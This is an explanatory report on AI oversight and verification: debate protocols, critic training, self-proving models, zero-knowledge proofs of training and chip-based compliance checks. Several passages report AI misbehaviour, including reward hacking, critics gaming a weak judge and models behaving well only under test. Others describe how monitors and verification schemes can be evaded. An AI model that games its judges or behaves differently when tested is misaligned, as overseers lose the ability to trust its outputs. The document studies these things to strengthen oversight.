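Language models couldn't yet hold a useful debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw each whole image, and one argued for the right digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a neural network that saw only four or six pixels of each image. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the one arguing for the wrong digit could choose misleading ones.

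| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side wins, liar may change digit | Honest side wins, liar must stick to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Requiring the liar to commit to one digit accounted for about half of the gain with six pixels and more than two-thirds with four. Like a cryptographic commitment, this rule is binding, so the liar can't change the claim to fit what is revealed later, but it doesn't hide the claim.

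The experiment is closer to the theorem's setting than to a real debate. The debaters were search programs that had full access to the judge and tried 10,000 continuations before each move, and they could not use language to mislead it.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knows which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano ran debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often make an argument whose flaw an honest opponent can't locate. They changed the rules to stop several other ways of cheating, such as evasion and ambiguity, but could not fix this one, which they called obfuscated arguments.

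They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number that is the product of two large primes. Suppose Alice wants to argue that it has no prime factors smaller than itself. She picks some number *X* and splits her claim into two, that there is no such factor below *X* and that there is none above it. Bob knows from a quick test that the number isn't prime, so at least one of her claims must be false. But if he could reliably tell which one, he could factor the number. The difficulty of factoring, which prevents cheating in Blum's coin flip, therefore makes it hard for Bob to identify a false claim in this debate.

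Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to defeat debate, because a judge could learn to recognise it. But as far as they could tell, a less obvious version could be built for every physics question they studied. In that version, the liar repeatedly picks a plausible supporting claim that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If ten such claims are independent, there is about a 99.9% chance that at least one is false, but neither debater knows which.

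The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because honest ones look much the same. In both cases, one debater considers a flaw very unlikely and the other insists there is one somewhere. One honest physics argument had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The debaters' largest disagreement over a single claim was whether it was about 100% or 96% likely to be true, which is hard for a judge to settle. Yet if 30 independent claims each have a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 29%.

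### Changing what the honest debater has to do

In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, Alice must write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob names a step that is wrong, and a person judges only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. An honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

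The disadvantage is the length of the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach an answer by a short route of its own, even when an argument that people can check would be too long for it to produce. For a large change to a program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to splitting claims but give Bob an easier task.

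1. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each is true.
3. Alice picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until they reach one that a person can judge.

In the RSA example, Bob no longer has to find the flaw, because he can give both of Alice's claims probabilities too low to support her conclusion. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she can't reliably say which estimate is off, or in which direction. The paper proves that Bob can always find estimates like these without using much more computing power than Alice.

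This makes Alice's task harder, because Bob can defeat an honest argument by slightly lowering his estimates for many small claims. She can win only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Suppose a proof needs all of its 30 independent steps to be right. If Bob lowers his estimate for each step from 99% to 96%, the chance that the proof is right falls from 74% to 29%. But if a claim needs only three of five independent tests to be reliable, lowering the estimate for each test from 90% to 87% reduces the chance that the claim holds only from 99% to 98%.

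If Alice can't find a stable argument, she loses even when she is right. The protocol therefore stops liars from benefiting from obfuscation, but it doesn't help with the long honest arguments that troubled Barnes and Christiano. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Stability was also hard to define. An early definition led to an error in the main theorem, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected.

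### Going back to a single prover

Debate needs two AIs with similar abilities, at least one of which has a reason to tell the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi, three cryptographers at MIT, think this may be unrealistic and return to a single prover in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026). They can't do so for every problem, because Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved that no such method works when the result may depend on every answer from the black box.

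Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the result is robust, meaning that it would stay the same if a small share of the human judgements behind it changed. The verifier can then make spot checks. Suppose the result can tolerate errors in 1% of the judgements. If the prover has misreported more than that, 459 random checks have a 99% chance of exposing at least one error. If it has misreported less, the result is still correct.

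They find the assumption natural because people make mistakes, and a developer can ask several people the same question. But it fits poorly with their example of a long legal contract, which they take from the 2023 debate paper. Companies have lost millions over a misplaced comma. If one clause in a thousand is disastrous, 459 spot checks will miss it more than half the time. A competing debater who has read the whole contract could point straight to that clause.

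### How real judges perform

These theorems all depend on people answering small questions correctly, or at least not too badly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested judges on little-known facts about science and technology, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

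Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI argued for one answer, their accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but the judges still scored only 7.6 points above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance.

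Repeating an interactive proof turns a small advantage into near certainty. If judges who are right 57.6% of the time made independent errors, a majority of 101 of them would be right about 94% of the time. Carro and colleagues found that weighted voting raised human judges' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. But no way of combining AI judges significantly improved on their starting accuracy, even with more judges, which suggests that they tend to make the same mistakes.

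A debater can exploit mistakes that judges share. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and named the culprit. In most debates, one side used extra length, jargon, fallacies or a misleading emphasis on early information. These tricks shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only tricks that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so the figure measures the effect of deliberate manipulation, not of ordinary debate. The verifier in Shamir's theorem only checks equations, so it has no such biases to exploit.

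A second AI helps a weak judge only if it is a good critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired five AI models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual puzzles. In three pairings, adding a second AI as critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with letting the first AI defend its answer alone, and in the other two it made no difference. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them.

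A single criticism helped as much as a longer exchange. This fits poorly with the theory that debate's power comes from extra rounds, though one counterexample is often enough to settle whether a program works. Elasky and colleagues also cite Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared four oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the supervised AI grew stronger.

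### Training with a critic

Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train AIs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

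With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to cheat, writing longer and longer criticisms in early runs and winning almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words, which also prevented it from explaining complicated flaws. They expect critics to learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. In a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to make spurious objections.

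Another approach is to train the AI to make its work easier to check. In the prover-verifier games of Kirchner and colleagues (2024), developers repeatedly train a model to write solutions that a small verifier can evaluate. Elasky and colleagues point out that this rewards readable reasoning more than true conclusions.

### Outputs that carry their own proof

A stricter approach replaces the human judge with a fixed program. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues trained networks to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove to a verifier that the answer is right. The work builds directly on interactive proofs, an idea from cryptography that Goldwasser helped invent in the 1980s.

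Asked for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, a model could answer 6 and add the equation 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. The equation implies that any number dividing both 84 and 30 also divides 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6.

Soundness in this scheme holds for every input and every model, but completeness holds only on average. A trained model can prove most of its answers, but not necessarily all. A badly trained model is therefore useless, but the verifier still rejects its wrong answers.

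Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose requiring proof for whole AI systems, not only for single answers. In their provably safe systems, a powerful AI's software and hardware could each run only with a proof that it meets a specification written by people.

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to decisions that must follow published rules. An AI returns its output with a proof, and an independent program checks the proof. Before acting on the output, the user publishes a cryptographic commitment to the question, the rules, the output and the proof on a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The user reveals the proof only in an audit, and can't replace it with a better one after something goes wrong. The paper presents working examples for taxes, self-driving cars and recommendations.

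A proof of this kind can show that a tax bill follows from some signed documents and a formal version of the tax code, but not that the documents are true or that the formal version matches the law. Avni and colleagues explicitly leave both problems aside, along with anything written in ordinary prose. Christiano's 2010 test for a friendly AI also depended on a definition that nobody had. AIs have since become good at writing formal proofs, so the difficulty is increasingly in deciding what to prove.

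Debate relies on people's judgments instead of a written specification, so its guarantees depend on how people behave. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used a computer to check one of the main theorems of doubly-efficient debate, which covers judges whose answers are partly random. The theorem assumes that these answers are independent and that their probabilities depend only on the question. But readers of Liu and colleagues' detective stories gave different verdicts on the same evidence when one side argued more manipulatively.

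## Can a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing it?

A proof that a tax bill is correct covers one output, but governments may also want to check the whole training run that produced a model. The European Union's AI Act applies extra rules to general-purpose models trained with more than about 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications). An American executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ until it was revoked in 2025. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, points out that both relied on figures that developers reported themselves.

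A developer could show how it trained a model by handing over its weights, data and code, but these are its most valuable secrets. The claims to check may also go beyond the total compute used. One example, from amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, is showing that training follows some agreed code and data.

### Inspecting a warhead without seeing it

Arms inspectors face a similar problem. To confirm that a country is dismantling real nuclear warheads, they must tell a warhead from a dummy without learning how the warhead works. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), which adapted zero-knowledge proofs to physical objects. Barak, a cryptographer, later argued that humanity could contain hostile AIs.

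The inspectors start with one warhead they believe is real, for example because they chose it at random from deployed missiles. They want to know whether a second object is the same. The host country shines neutrons through each object, and detectors behind it count how many get through. Those counts would reveal the design, so the host first loads each detector with a secret starting count.

Suppose 1,000 neutrons would reach a detector with nothing in the way, but only 300 would reach it through a real warhead. The host starts the detector's count at 700, so it ends at about 1,000. Every other detector also ends at about 1,000, so the inspectors learn nothing about the design. If a dummy lets 450 neutrons through, the count ends at about 1,150. Random variation is only about 32, the square root of 1,000, so the inspectors can detect the difference.

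The host might try to cheat by starting the dummy's detector at 550. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set goes behind which object. If the set adjusted for the dummy is placed behind the real warhead, its detector reads 850. A cheating host escapes detection half the time, like the impostor in the cave, and its chance of escaping detection in five rounds in a row is about 3%.

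The method shows that two objects match, but the inspectors need some other reason to believe that the first one is a real warhead. A training run consists of calculations, so it can't be inspected with neutrons, but someone with the right records can repeat it.

### Recomputing a random sample

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each using a batch of data. Anyone who has the code, the batch and the weights from before a step can redo that step. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed using this to check whether large training runs follow rules.

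1. The developer divides the run into segments of, say, 100 steps. For each segment it records the starting and final weights, the data, the code and any random numbers, and hashes the record.
2. It hashes these hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, which it publishes. This structure is called a Merkle tree. In a run with a million segments, the developer can later prove that a record belongs to the tree by revealing about 20 other hashes.
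3. The checker picks segments at random.
4. The developer hands over those records. The checker confirms that they match the published hash, reruns the segments and compares the final weights.

The checker must choose which segments to check after the developer has published the hash. Otherwise the developer could train those segments honestly and cheat in the rest. Each segment must also start with the weights the previous one ended with, so the developer can't join parts of different runs.

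If a fraction *f* of the segments is false, the chance that *k* random checks miss all of them is (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*. With 1% false and 300 checks, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the checker has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the run, so in a run with a million segments, the checker would redo only 0.03% of the work.

Rarer cheating is much harder to find. If 0.1% of the segments are false, the checker needs about 3,000 samples for the same 95% chance of finding one. If only one in a million is false, 300 samples will find it 0.03% of the time. Sampling is therefore better suited to checking the total amount of computing, since a developer would have to falsify many segments to hide a large amount. It is weaker against someone who plants a back door in a few steps.

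The commitment stops the developer from changing its records, but it doesn't keep them secret from a checker who has to rerun the recorded computation. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes rerunning it on computers cut off from all networks. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly proposes running privacy-preserving computations in a data centre that all parties have verified. In both designs, secrecy depends at least partly on controlling a building and its machines.

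### Why an honest rerun may not match

Computers round the results when they add numbers, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8 rounds to 101.

A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip most developers train on, splits long sums among many threads, which may finish in a different order each time. Different GPU models also group and round additions differently. The resulting differences are tiny, but they carry into later training steps, and changing even one digit gives a completely different hash.

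The checker could accept weights that are merely close to the recorded ones, but a dishonest developer could then hide small changes within the tolerance. The alternative is to force the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 GPUs by 1.6% with short passages and by 8.2% with passages four times as long. Larger runs often split each layer's calculation between GPUs, which is harder to make repeatable. In their tests, the existing settings that made it repeatable reduced the communication bandwidth between the chips by at least 64%.

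Chips also make undetected errors, roughly one per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A run that takes 10 million GPU-hours would therefore contain about 100 to 1,000 errors. An honest developer could fail a check because of them, and a dishonest one could blame deliberate changes to the run on faulty hardware.

### Turning a neural network into equations

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could keep even the sampled records to itself. It would first express the computation as equations, which cryptographers call constraints. Suppose a neuron multiplies the inputs 2 and 3 by the weights 4 and 5 and adds the results. The constraints are *a* = 2 × 4, *b* = 3 × 5 and *c* = *a* + *b*. The developer commits to all the values, including *a* and *b*, and proves that the values satisfy the constraints without revealing the values themselves. For functions that are awkward to write as equations,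 it proves that each input-output pair appears in a table of correct pairs.

The checker can use random tests to check many equations at once instead of going through billions of them individually. Suppose the developer claims that multiplying the matrices *A* and *B* gives *C*. The checker picks a random list of numbers *r*, multiplies *B* by *r* and then *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* multiplied by *r*. If *C* is wrong, the two will almost certainly differ. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes a trillion multiplications of individual numbers, and the test takes 300 million.

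Proof systems for neural networks use a more elaborate test of this kind, the sumcheck protocol. Like Shamir's theorem, it depends on testing polynomials at random points. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving facts about how a language model was trained, draws explicitly on cryptography and complexity theory, citing both the paper by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff and later work on algebraic methods for interactive proofs.

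### What the proofs cost

Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but making one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that AI chips are fast because they use 8- or 16-bit numbers, while proof systems use exact arithmetic on 31- to 256-bit numbers. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, but it can run on a single GPU by processing one layer at a time.

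*zkDL* (2023) introduced what it called the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. Later systems handled much larger models but mostly proved less about training.

| System | What it proves | Largest model (parameters) | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Training steps of an image network | Tens of millions | Not comparable |
| zkLLM | One pass of text through a model | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes |
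| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step that changes a small add-on | 13 billion | About 4 minutes, some 1,000 times the step itself |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on text the auditor picks | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 word fragments |
| FlashProve | Which model produced an answer | 400 billion | 70 to 95 times the ordinary computation |

FlashProve is by far the largest. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider can commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. FlashProve's developers include academic cryptographers. According to Razzaq (2026), *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, it handles 110 word fragments a second on one H100 with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The overhead in the table comes from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

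Anthropic released FlashProve's code, but the company Attestable, which announced fast proofs for a 31-billion-parameter model in August 2026, was less open. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* found that Attestable had not named its proof system or published anything that would let outsiders repeat the tests, so customers would have had to take the company's claims on trust.

Proving that a model produced an answer is much easier than proving how it was trained. At VeriLoRA's speed, proofs for 100,000 fine-tuning steps would take about 290 days, even though these steps leave most of the weights unchanged. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an earlier estimate that proving full training would multiply its cost by about 500,000, which would raise the cost of a $100 million run to $50 trillion.

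The developer could instead prove something about the finished model. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, prove that a model is close to the best one for the committed data, and zkLLMPoT proves that it reaches a claimed score. The computation needed for zkLLMPoT's proof doesn't depend on how many steps the training took. But for the same reason, a regulator can't learn from such a proof how much computing the developer used.

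### A proposal for the largest runs

In a June 2026 paper, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that the estimate of 500,000 applies to proofs of the entire calculation, and they propose combining zero-knowledge proofs with random sampling.

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the initial weights, the data and a private description of the model and the training procedure. It also publishes any limits it promises to keep, such as a maximum amount of computing.
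2. The auditor picks some of the training data at random. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the description.
3. During training, the developer publishes hashes of six sets of intermediate values for each layer at every step. A separate device on the network cables hashes the data that pass between machines.
4. The auditor signs the finished record and then reveals a random number that it committed to before training. This number determines what to check.
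5. The developer reruns the chosen steps and proves that the chosen values follow from the committed ones and, where they crossed the network, match the device's record.

Like Alice's commitment in Blum's coin flip, the auditor's keeps the choice hidden until the other side's record is final.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training normally expose the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. The private description is an advance because the auditor learns little about the design beyond the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

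Earlier systems also converted the model to exact arithmetic, so they proved a slightly different calculation from the one the chips had performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the chips' actual calculation, including the rounding, which takes about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition. The random test for matrices described above doesn't work with rounding, because the two sides it compares round differently even when *C* is correct. Their proof instead recomputes 4,605 randomly chosen entries of a matrix. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 10⁻²⁰.

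For a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, the suggested plan would add an estimated 2% to 10% to a training budget of $100 million. Most of that pays for making the chips add numbers in a fixed order. The proofs are still slow. A full training step takes about a second, but proving it would occupy 1,024 GPUs for seven hours and cost about $14,000. The plan therefore covers only ten full steps out of 100,000, plus 10,600 smaller checks, for about $326,000 in total.

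Checking a limit on training compute should be much cheaper, at $15,000 to $25,000. If the developer secretly trains a larger model, its weights won't match the shapes in the committed description. If it trains for more steps than it declared, the device on the cables will record too many messages. If it uses twice as much data as it committed to, half the steps will contain unlisted data, and seven random checks will have a 99% chance of catching this. If it uses only 10% more data, the same chance of detection will require 49 checks.

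The protocol is weaker against a developer who might cheat anywhere in the training run. The paper estimates that 500 to 1,000 random full-step checks would cost $7 million to $14 million, which could more than double the overhead. Even 1,000 checks would have only a 1% chance of finding one tampered step among 100,000.

### How far the proposal is from working

Most of these figures are estimates for a system that nobody has built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead of repeatable arithmetic on a much smaller model, and they warn that their assumed proving speed may be optimistic. They list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving a training step in the chips' own arithmetic for a model with at least one million parameters, when their main example has 405 billion. If that is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. They still think a deployable proof of concept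 could be ready in about three years, compared with six to ten for special verification chips.

The guarantee depends on the device on the cables as well as on mathematics. The device must record the traffic correctly, keep its key secret from the auditor and not help the developer cheat. It can't record traffic between GPUs inside the same machine. The design doesn't yet cover training spread over several data centres or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each word fragment. Many of the largest models, including Llama 4 Maverick, are mixture-of-experts models.

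One of the paper's authors has won a grant to continue the work. The project page, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), says the most likely failure is that no protocol will be both affordable and secure against attack. An automated review on the same page, by Claude Opus 5.5, questions whether proofs for the largest runs can ever be affordable enough to matter. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also prefers recomputation for now, with zero-knowledge proofs as a second option once they mature. Recomputation seems the safer choice while rerunning a sampled step takes seconds or minutes and proving it takes hours.

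### What a valid proof leaves open

A hash commits a developer to a specific dataset but doesn't show where the data came from or whether the dataset's description is accurate. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) gives a way to prove that a fine-tuning run used only permitted samples and stayed within quotas, but someone still has to decide which samples to permit. The June protocol could run a public classifier on random samples to estimate how much of the data is about dangerous biology, for example. A developer could still disguise forbidden material so that the classifier misses it.

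*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies computations that depend on an outside source, such as the web or a physical experiment. It proves that, in a standard idealised model, zero-knowledge proofs can't cover all such computations, even if the prover and the checker have much more time than the computation took. If the source signs each of its answers, such proofs become possible and efficient. For example, if a hospital signed its medical records, a developer could prove that it had trained on them without revealing them. The signatures would identify the hospital but wouldn't show that its records were accurate. Smart contracts similarly have to trust the oracles that supply their outside data.

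The proof also covers only the run that the developer declared. A developer could secretly use 10²⁵ operations to train a model, present the result as the "initial weights" of a second run, and correctly prove that the second run was small. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet found a way to prove where the initial weights came from. A developer could also train a separate model on undeclared machines, and no proof about the declared machines would reveal it.

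Even an accurate count of training operations may be a weaker guide to a model's abilities than it once was. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and some considerably fewer. A reply points out that the strongest models may be the exceptions. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Anthropic's argument that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, now drives the gains in capability. The June protocol doesn't cover this stage, because the model generates its own training examples as it trains.

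Finally, a developer can follow its declared training procedure exactly and still produce a dangerous model. The proof shows that the weights came from that procedure, but it doesn't show how the model will behave. A developer could test a model for safety, commit to the weights that passed, and use a system like FlashProve to show that customers receive the same weights. The proofs would still be valid if the model had learned to behave well only when it recognised a test.

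## Can rivals verify an AI agreement without trusting each other's machines?

Zero-knowledge proofs are too slow to cover a whole training run, but a chip can sign a statement about what it is running, which adds very little overhead. Some AI chips can already do this. Whoever checks the statement has to trust the chip, and governments competing over AI have little reason to trust each other's chips.

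### How an AI chip reports what it runs

Remote attestation starts at the factory, where the manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.

1. When the chip starts, it loads only system software that carries an approved signature. Engineers call this secure boot.
2. The chip hashes each piece of software before running it, and combines each new hash with the previous ones. The final hash therefore depends on every piece and on the order in which they loaded.
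3. A distant checker sends the chip a new random number, so that the operator can't replay an old report.
4. The chip signs the final hash together with the random number.
5. The checker verifies the signature and the certificate, and compares the hash with the one it expects from software it has read.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by the American research institute RAND, describes chips whose approved system software would record every job and sign a certificate for its result. The certificate could state, for example, that a model came from particular code and data. A limited version of this already exists.

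### An auditor in a box

A 2026 prototype, the auditor-in-a-box, replaces a human auditor with an open-weight language model inside a trusted execution environment. Two parties first sign a plan that lists the data each will supply, the code and prompts the box will run, and what it may release. They encrypt their data with a public key whose private half never leaves the box in readable form. Attestation lets both parties confirm that the box is running the code they agreed on.

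Suppose an AI company wants to know how people use its chatbot, and a customer doesn't want the company's staff to read her messages. In the prototype's worked example, the plan lets the company ask only what share of her conversations is about work. The model sorts the conversations, and ordinary code blocks personal details and very small counts. The company learns the percentages without seeing any of her messages.

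In the last step, ordinary code can limit the output to yes or no, so each run can release at most one bit, even if someone has tricked the model. An auditor who asked one question a week would learn at most 52 bits in a year.

Szabo wrote in 1997 that a protocol could not replace an intermediary who contributes insight. A language model partly removes this limit, because it can apply a rule written in ordinary English to data that nobody has described to it in advance. But because the model is open, a dishonest party can practise on its own copy until it finds a text that misleads the model. The prototype's developers suggest choosing at random between several models and letting each side add its own secret filter.

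They also let a party that the box has wrongly accused submit a correction or propose a second question that would clear it. A public log records every failed appeal, which exposes anyone who keeps trying variations until one passes.

The prototype isn't ready for real secrets, because anyone can log in to the demonstration as either party. Its developers think the approach could suit two people who trust the same cloud company, but for an agreement between the United States and China, they think the hardware would need to be inspected much more closely.

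### Whom the checker still has to trust

A chip's manufacturer could build in a hidden function, or issue a certificate to a machine that only imitates one of its chips. Inspectors would struggle to rule this out. According to the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*, nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

Attestation also requires trusting whoever holds the keys. An operator with a chip's secret key could sign a false report on an ordinary computer. Someone with the key that approves system software could make genuine chips load software that misreports what the chips are doing. A government might order a manufacturer in its own country to hand over either key.

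Finally, the checker relies on an enclosure around the machine that is under the operator's control. A company that rents a server can usually assume that the chip's manufacturer won't help the server's owner deceive it. A foreign inspector has to allow for the manufacturer, the data centre and the government working together, with plenty of spare chips on which to practise attacks. In 2025, academic researchers defeated several commercial trusted execution environments, and a government could devote far more resources to doing the same.

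According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after selling the chip, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Under an agreement between the United States and China, Chinese inspectors would have to trust reports from Nvidia's chips about American data centres, and American inspectors would have to trust reports from Huawei's chips about Chinese ones.

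### A design in which neither side trusts the other's chips

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2026, tries to avoid the need for electronics that both sides trust. According to the draft, nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build such electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In its design, each side relies on its own small devices and checks what the other side's devices send. The only parts both sides have to inspect are simple ones with no computing logic, such as a splitter made by fusing two strands of glass fibre.

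1. The host country groups its AI servers into units that can reach the outside only through monitored cables. A splitter copies the traffic to a tap, a simple device without software, which hashes the traffic and sends out only the hashes.
2. The host gets a copy of everything the tap sends. It recomputes the hashes to make sure that the tap isn't leaking anything else, and keeps the original traffic.
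3. Once it has the hashes, the checker picks some at random, as in Shavit's scheme for training runs. The host must bring the matching traffic into an isolated room inside its own data centre, with the details needed to repeat the computation.
4. At least three groups of computers in the room repeat the computation and compare it with the agreed rules. The host trusts one group, the checker trusts another, and an outside party trusts the third.
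5. A result leaves the room only if all the groups agree. If nothing is wrong, it need only list the hashes that passed.

A tap could still be rigged to hide a message in the timing or colour of its light signals. To prevent this, the host converts the light into electrical signals and sends the hashes on at its own pace. Another splitter returns a copy of the hashes to the tap, so the checker can tell whether the host has altered them.

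Repeating an AI computation takes powerful chips, which neither side can fully vouch for. The design gives such a chip the inputs but not the host's claimed result, and a much simpler device compares the two results. Without the claimed result, a compromised chip can't easily fake a match. If zero-knowledge proofs come to require little enough computation, they could replace the isolated room, and the checker's devices would not need to handle the host's secrets for this check.

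The draft assumes that a cheating government wants to avoid getting caught, so the risk of exposure deters it much as a deposit would in b-money. But a mismatch may also come from a hardware error, as it can when training is rerun, and the agreement would soon collapse if the checker treated every mismatch as a violation. The draft leaves it to the two sides to agree on how to tell errors from cheating.

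The taps are useless if information can go around them, so the design also needs guards, cameras and sensors for radio and sound. It aims to keep hidden channels well below a few thousand bits per second, not to eliminate them. At 100 bits per second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 2,500 years. But the same channel could carry a million characters of text a day, enough for someone who wants a few valuable answers from a model.

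Nobody has built the whole system. The draft doesn't settle how to install the taps securely or power them. Training is also harder to monitor than answering users' questions. A few hundred chips can answer questions as a self-contained unit, but monitoring a large training run may require treating the whole data centre as one unit or tapping much faster internal cables.

### Proving that nothing else ran

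Suppose Alice runs a data centre and has a valid signed certificate for every job she has reported. The certificates can show that those jobs ran approved programs, but they can't show that she ran no other jobs.

Baker and colleagues divide the checker's work into four tasks: confirming that the declared jobs ran as described, that they followed the rules, that the declared computers did nothing else of importance, and that there are no hidden data centres. A sensible cheat will look for the weakest check, and will build a hidden data centre if inspectors would catch 99% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres.

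Inspectors can compare the electricity a known data centre uses with the work its host has declared, but this comparison has a margin of error. If 100,000 chips are running and the comparison could be off by 5%, the host could hide the work of 5,000 chips.

Inspectors could also fill the machines' memory with random data, then require the host to return randomly chosen pieces by a deadline. If the host had deleted some of the data to make room for a secret program, it couldn't return those pieces without fetching them from another server. That takes one or two millionths of a second, at least ten times as long as reading local memory, but according to the MIRI draft, nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can detect the difference. The test also interrupts normal work, for tens of minutes if it covers only the fast memory and for hours if it includes the disks.

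Inspectors can't use any of these measurements to find a data centre they don't know about. For that, they need to know where the chips are. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. But the records would be incomplete if inspectors couldn't trace older chips, or if a country with its own factories didn't report all the chips they made.

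Inspectors would also look at satellite images, company accounts and the records of firms that supply data centres. A government could build one underground or even underwater, but it would probably need more contractors, any of whom might reveal it.

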